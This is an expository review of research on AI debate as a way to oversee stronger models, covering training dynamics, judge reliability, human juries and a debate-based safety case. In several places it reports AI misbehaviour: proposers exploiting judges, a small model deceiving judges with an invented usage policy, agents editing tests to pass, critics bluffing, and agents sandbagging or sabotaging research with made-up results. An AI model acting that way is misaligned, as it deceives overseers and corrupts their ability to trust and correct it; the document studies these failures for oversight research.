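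*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) measured computing time, though for collaborative debate, which has no weaker judge and no winner. DPO on the models' discussions took 0.73 to 1.68 GPU hours, compared with 0.075 to 0.58 for DPO on a single model's answers. Training on the discussions produced better models in all eight settings tested.

### Smaller updates and half the practice

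Kenton and colleagues expected debate training to take longer because they had cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights, so at a quarter of the rate, a model needs about four times as many updates to move them equally far in the same direction. Arnesen and colleagues, who trained debaters with a form of DPO, also got stronger debaters by lowering the learning rate in the second round, but the same change did not help their consultants.

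Training both roles at once splits the batch between them. For each problem, Kenton and colleagues picked one turn of the debate at random, generated everything before it once, sampled several versions of that turn, and trained the model only on those versions. When the chosen turn was the critique, the model got no practice at solving the problem. In debates with a rebuttal, only about a third of the problems trained the opening solution.

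The proposer and critic also shared one set of weights. Irving and colleagues suggested this in 2018 because it keeps the debaters equally strong. Kenton and colleagues warn that sharing weights may make the two roles interfere with each other's learning, but separate weights would take twice the memory. They report no run with separate weights, so the size of the effect is unknown. The biography writer and its critic had separate weights, and accuracy still dipped at first, so training can start slowly even without shared weights.

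The three RLAIF runs differed only in their random seeds, so none of them used debate's lower learning rate, and we can't tell how much of the delay comes from debate itself. The lower rate could also explain some of debate's main benefit, its apparent stability, because a model that learns more slowly should also take longer to learn how to exploit its judge. Researchers could test this by running RLAIF at a quarter of the rate for four times as long.

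Kenton and colleagues could also plot accuracy against how far the model has moved from its starting point, instead of against training steps. They have not published this check for debate, but *RLAC* did it for the biographies. The writer model trained on the fixed reward model kept moving away from its starting point without a matching gain in accuracy, so slower learning would probably not have fixed that baseline.

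### Why two learners can go round in circles

A model that trains against a frozen judge has a fixed target. In debate, each side's best strategy depends on the other side's current strategy, and both strategies keep changing. Training may never settle on an equilibrium, where each side's strategy is the best response to the other's, even if one exists.

*Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization* (2025) gives the example of two rock-paper-scissors players who both start with rock and always switch to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one. Both play paper next, then scissors, then rock again. The equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Over a full cycle the players use each move equally often, but neither ever plays the equilibrium strategy.

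*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) explains that for a large family of learning methods, the average of all the strategies played approaches an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, but the final strategy may not. Developers normally deploy the final version of a model, not a random choice among all its earlier versions.

A small example also shows why a lower learning rate helps. One player chooses a number x to make the product xy as large as possible, and the other chooses y to make it as small as possible. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players follow the gradient with learning rate η, each step gives

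new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

and therefore

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The players circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. With a learning rate of 0.1, they are 64% farther from it after 100 steps than at the start. With a quarter of that rate, they need 400 steps to go about as far round the circle, but end up only 13% farther away. The lower rate makes training steadier but slower, and the players still never reach the equilibrium.

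A common way to stop the circling is to pull each player towards a reference strategy. According to *GARIP* (2026), a fixed reference does stop it, but the players settle at a compromise between the reference and the true equilibrium. A reference that moves with the players works better. The method behind DeepNash, a system that plays the board game Stratego, replaces its reference at intervals, while *GARIP* uses a running average. The running average helped only in games where ordinary self-play circled.

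### Did the debaters go round in circles?

Irving and colleagues described how debate training could fall into a cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest, and then the critic forgets how to expose lies because it no longer encounters any. The proposer starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents can sometimes prevent this. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not.

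The win rate stays level when both sides improve at the same speed, so it can't show on its own whether debaters are improving. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched proposers and critics from different points in a training run, taken every 5% of the run, with critiques limited to 100 words. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points neither side improved consistently. The proposer's accuracy on test problems also levelled off about 40% of the way through.

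Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through strategies. Players who cycle through rock, paper and scissors seem to make endless progress against recent opponents, because each new move beats the opponent's previous one. The debaters' progress stopped, which is modest evidence that their strategies had stabilized. But the test covered one run and compared only versions close together in training, so it could have missed a slow cycle.

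The critic also seems to have stopped improving well before the proposer did, so a changing opponent may explain some of the early delay but is a weaker explanation for the later delay.

If a frozen critic worked as well as a trained one, developers could use the whole batch to train the proposer. The best-of-N results from Arcadia Alignment left this possible, but frozen critics brought no gain in the Gemini runs. *RLAC* tested this on programming, where the critic proposed inputs that might break a program. A frozen critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds because the programmer model learned to avoid the errors this critic looked for. A trained critic's rate stayed above 39%, and its programmer finished with 93.3% on a standard test, compared with 92.1% for the frozen critic's programmer.

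### Learning from the judge's verdicts

In the main Gemini runs, the critic's reward levelled off early. In separate runs, critics trained on the true answers learned to recognise wrong solutions but were slow to learn how to change the judge's decision. This suggests that lack of ability was not what made the reward level off in the main runs.

Changing the judge's mind was harder in those runs than in a debate, because the critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones. The slow progress therefore doesn't show how fast critics learn in debate. Inconsistent verdicts may partly explain the slow progress, though Kenton and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

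Inconsistent verdicts slow learning because training often rewards the wrong solution. This can happen, for example, when training compares a right solution that the judge accepts 60% of the time with a wrong one that it accepts 40% of the time.

| Votes on each solution | Right solution scores higher | Tie | Wrong solution scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |

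Kenton and colleagues used eight votes per solution, which makes the reward much more reliable. In debate, however, the reward also depends on which critique the solution happens to receive. Each sampled solution got a single critique, and every vote came from a judge who had read it. A right solution with a clever but false critique can score lower than a wrong solution with a weak critique, and extra votes won't correct this. Sampling several critiques of each solution would help, but would take more compute.

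The pairwise version of RLAIF, in which the judge chose between two solutions, had the opposite problem of learning quickly from a poor signal. Of the methods Kenton and colleagues tried, it was the most like DPO, which also learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It taught the model the judge's preferences more efficiently than ordinary RLAIF did, and the model exploited the judge sooner.

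This preliminary experiment had no separate test problems and used reinforcement learning, not DPO. A model trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs might behave differently, because it could not keep testing new ways to exploit the judge during training. Still, the experiment shows that a training method can teach a model the judge's preferences faster without teaching it the task any better.

### A failed attempt with small models

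Training could take even longer in prover-estimator debate, because the estimator has to adapt fully to every new version of the prover. In the main run of Guan and Hou's failed attempt, which used 1-billion-parameter models, the prover received at most 20 updates. A penalty for moving away from the starting model further limited how much the prover changed.

Training penalized the estimator by the squared difference between the probability it gave a claim and the truth, so an estimator that always outputs 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. The trained estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a sample debate from a run with 3-billion-parameter models, its probabilities stayed close to 50% at every stage, although it had access to the whole passage. An 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds and did no better.

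Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not just due to scale, but they acknowledge that their models were small, their debates shallow and their rewards noisy. Their provers often could not divide a claim into relevant parts, so the experiment did not test whether a model that can play the game would learn to play it honestly. The experiment shows that very small models fail with little training, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

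The proposed remedies would make training slower. They involve training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then updating it many times for each update of the prover and lowering the prover's learning rate.

### What debaters can learn from a judge

The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters already play perfectly, but in training they have to learn what the judge will accept. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this learning problem mathematically in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In each round, the proposer answers a yes-or-no question, the debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know what kinds of judge are possible, but not which one they have, and they never see the true answers. The goal is for the proposer to give as few wrong answers as possible over all the rounds.

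Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong half the time for as long as they play, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Both debaters know that the answer to every question but one is "no", but the judge accepts "no" only if the proposer picks the right one of two arguments or the critic lets the answer pass. Nothing indicates which argument is right, so a determined critic can make the proposer lose half of these debates.

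For the one remaining question, the debaters don't know the answer at first, but the judge's verdict always reveals it. If this question keeps coming up, a proposer who ignores the verdict and guesses at random will be wrong half the time. By Lechner and colleagues' standard, this is still optimal play, because no proposer can guarantee losing fewer than half its debates. The example proves that limiting worst-case losses does not guarantee learning. But a sensible proposer would remember the first verdict, so the example doesn't show that competition slows real models down.

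Another example from Lechner and colleagues shows why a critic needs to try hard. A critic loses every debate against a perfect proposer, so one that considers only its worst case has no reason to make an effort. If the critic gives way, there is a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with a wrong answer, which the judge accepts every time and the proposer never corrects. If the critic always objects, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose scoring critics only on the debates they could have won.

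They suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But in their model, cooperating debaters share the goal of making as few mistakes as possible, and a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't reward that directly. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but warned that without a definition of honesty to enforce, the debaters could collude by telling lies that agree with each other.

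Lechner and colleagues also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers, even when the debaters cooperate. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best learner might make with a perfect judge, and k the number of wrong verdicts. Leaving out constant factors, the worst cases compare as follows:

learning from a judge's verdicts: d × k mistakes

learning from the true answers, k of them misreported: k + √(k × d) + d mistakes

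With d = 10 and k = 100, that is about 1,000 mistakes compared with about 140. Learning from verdicts is more fragile because the debaters never find out whether an answer was right.

These are worst cases, in which errors come when they do the most damage. In the Gemini runs, the proposer improved even though the judge made many errors, so errors evidently do less damage in ordinary training. But a critic that learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses would cause errors that are far from random, which could bring training closer to the worst case.

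### When the slower method is better

RLAIF reached its peak quickly and then declined, while debate levelled off at a higher accuracy. Which is better depends on how long training lasts and whether the developer can tell when RLAIF has peaked. For example, RLAIF might raise accuracy from 65% to 73% in 200 steps and then lose a point every 100 steps, while debate might take 800 steps to climb from 65% to 75% and stay there.

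| Training steps | RLAIF | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73% | 67.5% |
| 400 | 71% | 70% |
| 800 | 67% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 75% |

RLAIF is the better choice for a developer who can train for only 400 steps. By 1,000 steps, RLAIF would lose all the accuracy it had gained, but a developer who can't measure accuracy might not notice because the judge's rewards would keep rising.

The right stopping point for one set of problems may be wrong for another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the improvement and the decline that followed both happened faster. So if developers find a stopping point on problems with known answers, it may not work on tasks without them.

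Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that a model might need more capacity to win debates than to know the answers. Debate would then produce weaker systems, and developers would be less likely to use it. The researchers also saw reasons for hope. Ordinary reinforcement learning often trains an extra network and discards it afterwards, so debate isn't unusual in needing one. Arguing against one's own ideas may also be a good way to think. And if other methods produce stronger models whose answers nobody can explain, those models may be too dangerous to use, so waiting for debate to catch up could be acceptable.

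In the Gemini runs, the proposer trained with debate was no weaker than the one trained with RLAIF, at least on competition mathematics. Debate's disadvantage there was that training took more steps, required the model to write critiques as well as solutions, and needed more complicated software. Using the finished model involves none of this extra work, because Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer.

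Irving and colleagues also pointed out that debate needs human judgements, while a competitor could train models in a simulated world that needs none and runs much faster. Kenton and colleagues expect existing AI models to judge most debates used in training, leaving people to design the rules and audit the results. This would remove most of the delay from human judging, but training would then depend on a judge that the debaters can learn to exploit.

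## How far the results extend to frontier systems

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 work as agents for hours or days at a time, running programs, looking things up and acting on what they find. But debate experiments have mostly used older models on questions that fit on a page.

| | Debate experiments with the most capable models | Frontier systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Judge usually one version or one size below the debaters | Widest where people have to judge |
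| Answers | A number, a grid or a program that a computer can check | Often partly a matter of judgement |
| Length | One solution and a few short speeches | Attempts of up to millions of tokens |
| Judge | Usually from the same family as the debaters | Probably an earlier model from the same developer |

### Predicting the effect of a wider gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how well judges would cope with much stronger debaters. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. Each model received one rating for judging and another for getting a judge to reach the wrong verdict:

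chance of a right verdict = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters' rating. The judge is right 50% of the time if the ratings are equal and 91% of the time if the judge's rating is 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. The models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to a 2025 version of GPT-4o, debated 20 questions from each of four datasets, over three rounds with assigned sides.

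On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and a set of logic problems, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both abilities stayed mostly flat as models became more capable. Engels and colleagues find the pattern promising because a model that specialised in judging might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

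The result is weaker evidence about debate's advantage, because a more capable judge would also answer more TruthfulQA questions correctly without debate. We would also expect the debaters' flat rating if extra skill helped the honest and dishonest sides equally, and these debaters had not been trained to win.

Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model judges a somewhat stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, so the two slopes are equal. The final debaters are 400 points above the first judge in general ability, which is the general gap. The first judge is nevertheless as good at judging as the final debaters are at misleading, so the domain gap is 0. With n stages, the judge leads by 400 − 400/n points at each stage, and

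chance that every stage succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^(1/n − 1))ⁿ

| Stages | Judge's lead at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |

Adding stages makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, so two stages work best here. The chain helps only because judging is easier than misleading in this example. If judges and debaters of equal general ability were evenly matched, the domain gap would also be 400. The chance of success would then be 9% with one stage, 6% with two and 2% with four.

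Engels and colleagues used their measured slopes for debate to estimate a 51.7% chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of stages. A judge tossing a coin in a single debate would be right 50% of the time, so the estimate implies almost no useful oversight at that gap. The weakest and strongest models they tested were only 274 points apart, so the estimate assumes that the measured trends continue well beyond the data. The data for each trend came from 20 questions.

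### People as judges

People who know little about a subject are the clearest test of a wide gap. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people. In one of them, with roughly 90 participants, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those participants started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

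Debate with Claude Opus 4.5 corrected many of these people, but they were still wrong on 42% of questions. This would be a weak training signal, though developers might be able to improve it. When Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read debates alone and in groups, 61.3% of their verdicts were correct. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were correct 75% of the time, but made up only 28% of the total. A developer could reward models only on confident verdicts. However, the debaters in this experiment weren't competing for a reward, and debaters in training would learn to make judges confident whether or not the verdicts were correct.

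Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate, but most of them already knew many of the answers, which left little room to improve. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed them to hold a true or false general belief, which brought their starting accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. So part of the difference between people and models may come from how much they knew at the start. These results are hard to interpret, though, because a model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions.

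Carro and colleagues also tested juries, which other researchers had proposed as a defence against debaters who exploit one judge's weaknesses.

| Jury | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| People, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People who discussed the question | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Seven judges, all Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
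| Seven judges from a mix of models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for votes are the accuracy of group decisions, and the others are averages over individual jurors. Voting worked best for people, and discussion added nothing to what they had learned from the debate. Among the AI juries, discussion helped only the mixed ones. In the all-Claude Sonnet 4 juries, jurors in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed juries the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the right answer. The mixed jurors also had different invented personalities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the variety of models caused the improvement. Increasing a jury from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference.

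Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard only because answering them took specialist knowledge. None required long chains of reasoning, and no outside expert had checked the answers.

### When deferring to the model passes for oversight

A person can seem to supervise a model well without checking any of its answers. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. This looked like early evidence that people could supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves.

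Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. They found no such pattern in questions about long stories. Participants had no time to read the stories in full, so they could rarely answer these questions from their own knowledge.

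An invented example shows how well this strategy can score. A person knows the answers to 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions and guesses the others, getting about 65 right. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 30 known questions and copies the model on the other 70, the pair gets about 82 right. That is better than either does alone, but the person has caught none of the model's errors on the 70 questions where oversight was needed. As models improve, the pair's score will rise and the person will contribute less to it.

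In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a GPT-4-written list of things to look into. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%, so neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4 every time. Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took it as a good sign when they found nothing that contradicted the answer.

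Neither group read a debate, so this is not evidence against debate. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers scored 73%, and the model alone scored 75%. In open consultancy, a model argues for the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any other oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model. Carro and colleagues assigned sides to their consultants, so their study didn't test open consultancy.

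A judge can't simply agree with the AI when two debaters defend different answers, but it can copy a critic that is free to agree with the proposer. The AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments may have done this, so a fair test of oversight should compare the judge with a baseline that always accepts the stronger model's answer.

### The abandoned code debates

A team at New York University tried to create a much wider gap in reasoning ability, and *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains why they gave up. People who had never programmed read a short piece of code and had to decide which of two possible outputs was right. They could question the models and search the web. If debate worked here, it might also help experts supervise AI systems that understood things no person did.

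The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies with assigned sides.

| Pilot | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier code | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder code | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

Consultancy did so well because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. For example, one question asked about a function that counts the sentences beginning with the word "I", given the input "Hello world". The consultant assigned to argue, wrongly, that the answer was 1 appealed to the "metaphorical" meaning of the code, and the judge rejected this argument. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions suggested misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to arguing for the right answer. On harder questions it was more willing to argue for wrong answers, but the honest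 debater also made more mistakes.

Both wrong verdicts in the first set of debates concerned the same function, which resembled a base converter but subtracted the base instead of dividing by it. Given 8 and base 3, it returned 222, while a real converter would return 22. This may be the only question in that pilot with a very tempting wrong answer, and ten debates are too few to say more.

The author does not count the project as a negative result for debate, because it was meant to test whether debate protects people from models that can fool them, and these models could not fool people. The judges also made little use of the web search, and one searched for a variable name as if it were part of the programming language. Without outside facts to appeal to, a non-programmer would have had no way to notice if a model better at lying had invented a false but consistent version of Python.

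The author thought the experiment might work with a model that lacked the usual training against deception. Frontier models now reason about code far better than either debater in these pilots, so competence is less of an obstacle, but they may still refuse to argue for a wrong answer.

### Tasks without an answer key

Training experiments use mathematics because a computer can check the final answer. Many of the tasks developers would want debate for are fuzzy, meaning that quality is partly or wholly a matter of judgement. Kenton and colleagues cite summarising long documents, open-ended research and decisions that trade one value against another. Even programming is partly fuzzy because, as they point out, a coding agent should write maintainable code and should not pass its tests in ways that defeat the user's purpose.

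Debate could work differently on fuzzy tasks. A correct solution to a competition problem has no serious flaw, so a critic who attacks it has to invent one. Even a good essay or research plan has real weaknesses, so the critic can make true objections to it, and the judge has to decide how much they matter. A critic could win by making small faults sound serious, without saying anything false. Existing experiments don't show how judges would respond.

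It would also be hard to tell whether debate was helping. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, instead of an answer key. But that judge could be deceived too. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a small Llama model learned to deceive both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. It refused the request as a violation of the usage policy, made up a policy that fitted the request, and added an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate.

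No critic took part in that training. Debate might well have stopped this trick, because an opponent would have had a strong reason to point out that the policy was made up. But a researcher who relied on the powerful judge's scores would have recorded the trick as a great success. People therefore need to read a sample of the outputs in fuzzy experiments, at least until researchers know which judges they can trust.

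Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers should check whether a judge rejects a flawed solution for the right reason, as well as whether it reaches the right verdict. They assembled long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, in which experts had marked or described specific errors. If debate did worse on harder questions, researchers could use this information to tell whether judges found the arguments harder to follow or debaters had turned to misleading arguments because telling the truth no longer gave them much of an advantage. The second problem would be worse for training, because it would mean rewarding dishonesty.

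### Work that takes hours or days

Kenton and colleagues say that a single attempt at an agent's task can run to millions of tokens, which makes it impractical for people to judge attempts quickly enough for training. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words. In the mathematics experiment, the critic had at most 150 words to attack a solution to one problem.

Debate should also save the judge the most work on long tasks, since a critic who can point to one bad step spares the judge from reading the others. For example, if a coding agent edits the tests so that its program will pass, the critic can quote the edit and the judge can look at it. Other failures can't be traced to a single step. An agent may ignore a promising approach, or make many reasonable choices that together produce a misleading result. A critic would then have to explain a pattern, and could run into the problem of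 obfuscated arguments.

An agent's work also depends on things outside the transcript, such as what a website showed or how a program behaved on one machine. The judge can check claims about these things only if somebody recorded them in a form the debaters can't alter. The reading experiments solved a small version of this problem with software that verified quotations, and agents' logs would need something similar.

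None of the debate training experiments described so far used agents that worked for hours. The best results come from competition mathematics, programming problems and grid puzzles, where each task is short and self-contained. These results are better evidence for using a critic on individual steps of an agent's work than for holding a debate about the whole of it.

### Judges related to the debaters

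In every pair that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic came from the same model family as the judge and was the same model as the proposer. They accept that such a critic may miss the same errors as the judge, and say they plan to test critics from other families.

Suppose a proposer makes 100 errors, and the critic and the judge would each miss 20 of them. About four errors will go undetected if the two miss errors independently, but 20 will if they miss the same ones, because the critic then catches nothing the judge would miss. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the true figure is probably between the two.

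Debate doesn't seem to need a judge from the same model family as the debaters. Arcadia Alignment used Claude debaters with a Qwen judge, and its critics still made the proposer more accurate on programs. Among Carro and colleagues' AI judges, only GPT-5.2 gained significantly without an assigned belief, and it comes from a different developer than the Claude debaters. The judges differed in many other ways, so this comparison only weakly suggests that using a judge from another developer does no harm. A direct test would keep the debaters and questions the same and swap in a judge of equal ability from another family.

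### Whether each generation can judge the next

Researchers worried about a wide gap in ability between judge and debaters are usually told that it can be avoided. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current models as judges when they train the next generation. The judge would then always be only a little weaker than the debaters, as in most of the successful experiments.

The Gemini experiment imitated this situation, and at its peak the proposer trained with debate was only 8 percentage points better than the judge at solving the test problems. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge its actual successor, Opus 4.6, and this pair gained more from debate than any other. The three pairs in their study that gained on code and puzzles were also the most capable. As models became more capable, judges tended more often to check criticisms themselves instead of accepting them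 on the critic's authority. A few months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had found no benefit with smaller models. This trend is encouraging for frontier systems, although the two sets of experiments also differed in format and tasks.

Consecutive models can also differ widely in ability. On the grid puzzles, Opus 4.6's solve rate was at least 32 percentage points higher than Opus 4.5's. Debate still helped, so it can work despite a large gap in solving ability if the judge can still check an answer. But developers can't assume the gap will be small on every task just because the judge is only one version older.

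A small capability gap between the model and the judge doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Without a critic, the Gemini proposer learned to exploit a judge that was almost as good at mathematics as the proposer. The Llama model in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was much weaker than the two large judges it deceived. Training reinforces answers that the judge wrongly scores highly, so a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes without being more capable than the judge.

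Making the judge almost as capable as the debaters could also remove the benefit of debate. When a Qwen model judged debates between copies of itself, debate did no better than consultancy, because the judge could already classify almost every solution correctly. Carro and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from debate because it was too close in ability to the debaters. The best judge may be noticeably weaker than the critic but still able to follow the debate. If so, developers would have to find the right range of ability again for each generation of models and each kind of task.

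The chain adds a further risk, because each new judge learns from the verdicts of the one before. If each generation has a 95% chance of being trustworthy when its judge is trustworthy, the chance that the first ten are all trustworthy is about 60%. Errors may also pass from one generation to the next. A proposer trained by a judge that always rejects a certain kind of correct answer may stop giving such answers, and would then judge them poorly when it became the judge. Human audits could catch this if they covered questions with that kind of answer.

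All of this evidence concerns a single generation of models judging the next. No published experiment appears to have trained a model with debate, used it to judge the training of a stronger one, and measured whether verdicts got better or worse over several generations. The reply is plausible for the next generation of models but largely untested beyond it.

### The four claims of a safety case

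A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. The hypothetical system is an agent that does AI research inside a company, on tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by inventing results.

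| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible | Partial: in the Gemini runs, progress levelled off without obvious cycling | Proof that the agent isn't holding back |
| An agent that plays this well gives right answers in nearly all cases | Partial: proofs for stable arguments, and better accuracy on competition mathematics | Evidence that real research questions are stable and that human judgements are good enough |
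| The agent stays as accurate once in use | None from debate experiments | A test of continued training during real work |
| The setting can tolerate the errors that remain | An outline of the precautions | A tested setting, and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

On the first claim, the largest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A critic might never use its best arguments against a certain kind of lie, to keep people from learning about them. Progress would level off, just as it would if the agent had run out of ways to improve. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their suggestions is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the critic soon starts winning much more often, one of the two was underperforming before.

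The second claim requires a game in which both sides do best by being honest. The Gemini critic often bluffed, and Kenton and colleagues accept this so long as the proposer's answers improve. Their result therefore supports the claim about right answers, but not the idea that honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Research also depends on judgement that experts may be unable to explain, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Buhl and colleagues worry that a true answer based on such judgement might have no step-by-step defence, and that a debater could defend a false one by changing a word's meaning between parts of the argument.

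To support the third claim, the developer would continue to hold debates about the agent's actions after deployment and train on the verdicts. This should stop the agent from behaving well in training and badly afterwards, since training never ends. The developer would also have to run debates for as long as the system is in use, which Kenton and colleagues' approach avoids by keeping only the proposer's first answer.

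The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the agent can make it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and 0.1% of them are bad, the developer should expect about 10 bad actions, and the case holds only if sabotage would take clearly more than that. An agent that worked ten times as long would take about 100 bad actions at the same error rate. So as agents work for longer, debate has to become more accurate to provide the same level of safety.

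The developers would also hold several debates about the final paper and use it only if it passed them all. If each debate misses 20% of false papers and the misses are independent, five debates will let through only 0.03% of false papers, but if all five miss the same papers, they will let through 20%.

Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the argument was not strong with the techniques available then. The Gemini experiment has since strengthened the first two claims. Even a complete version of the argument would apply only where it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm. If an agent could do great damage with one or two actions, the third and fourth claims both fail, because further training can't undo the damage.
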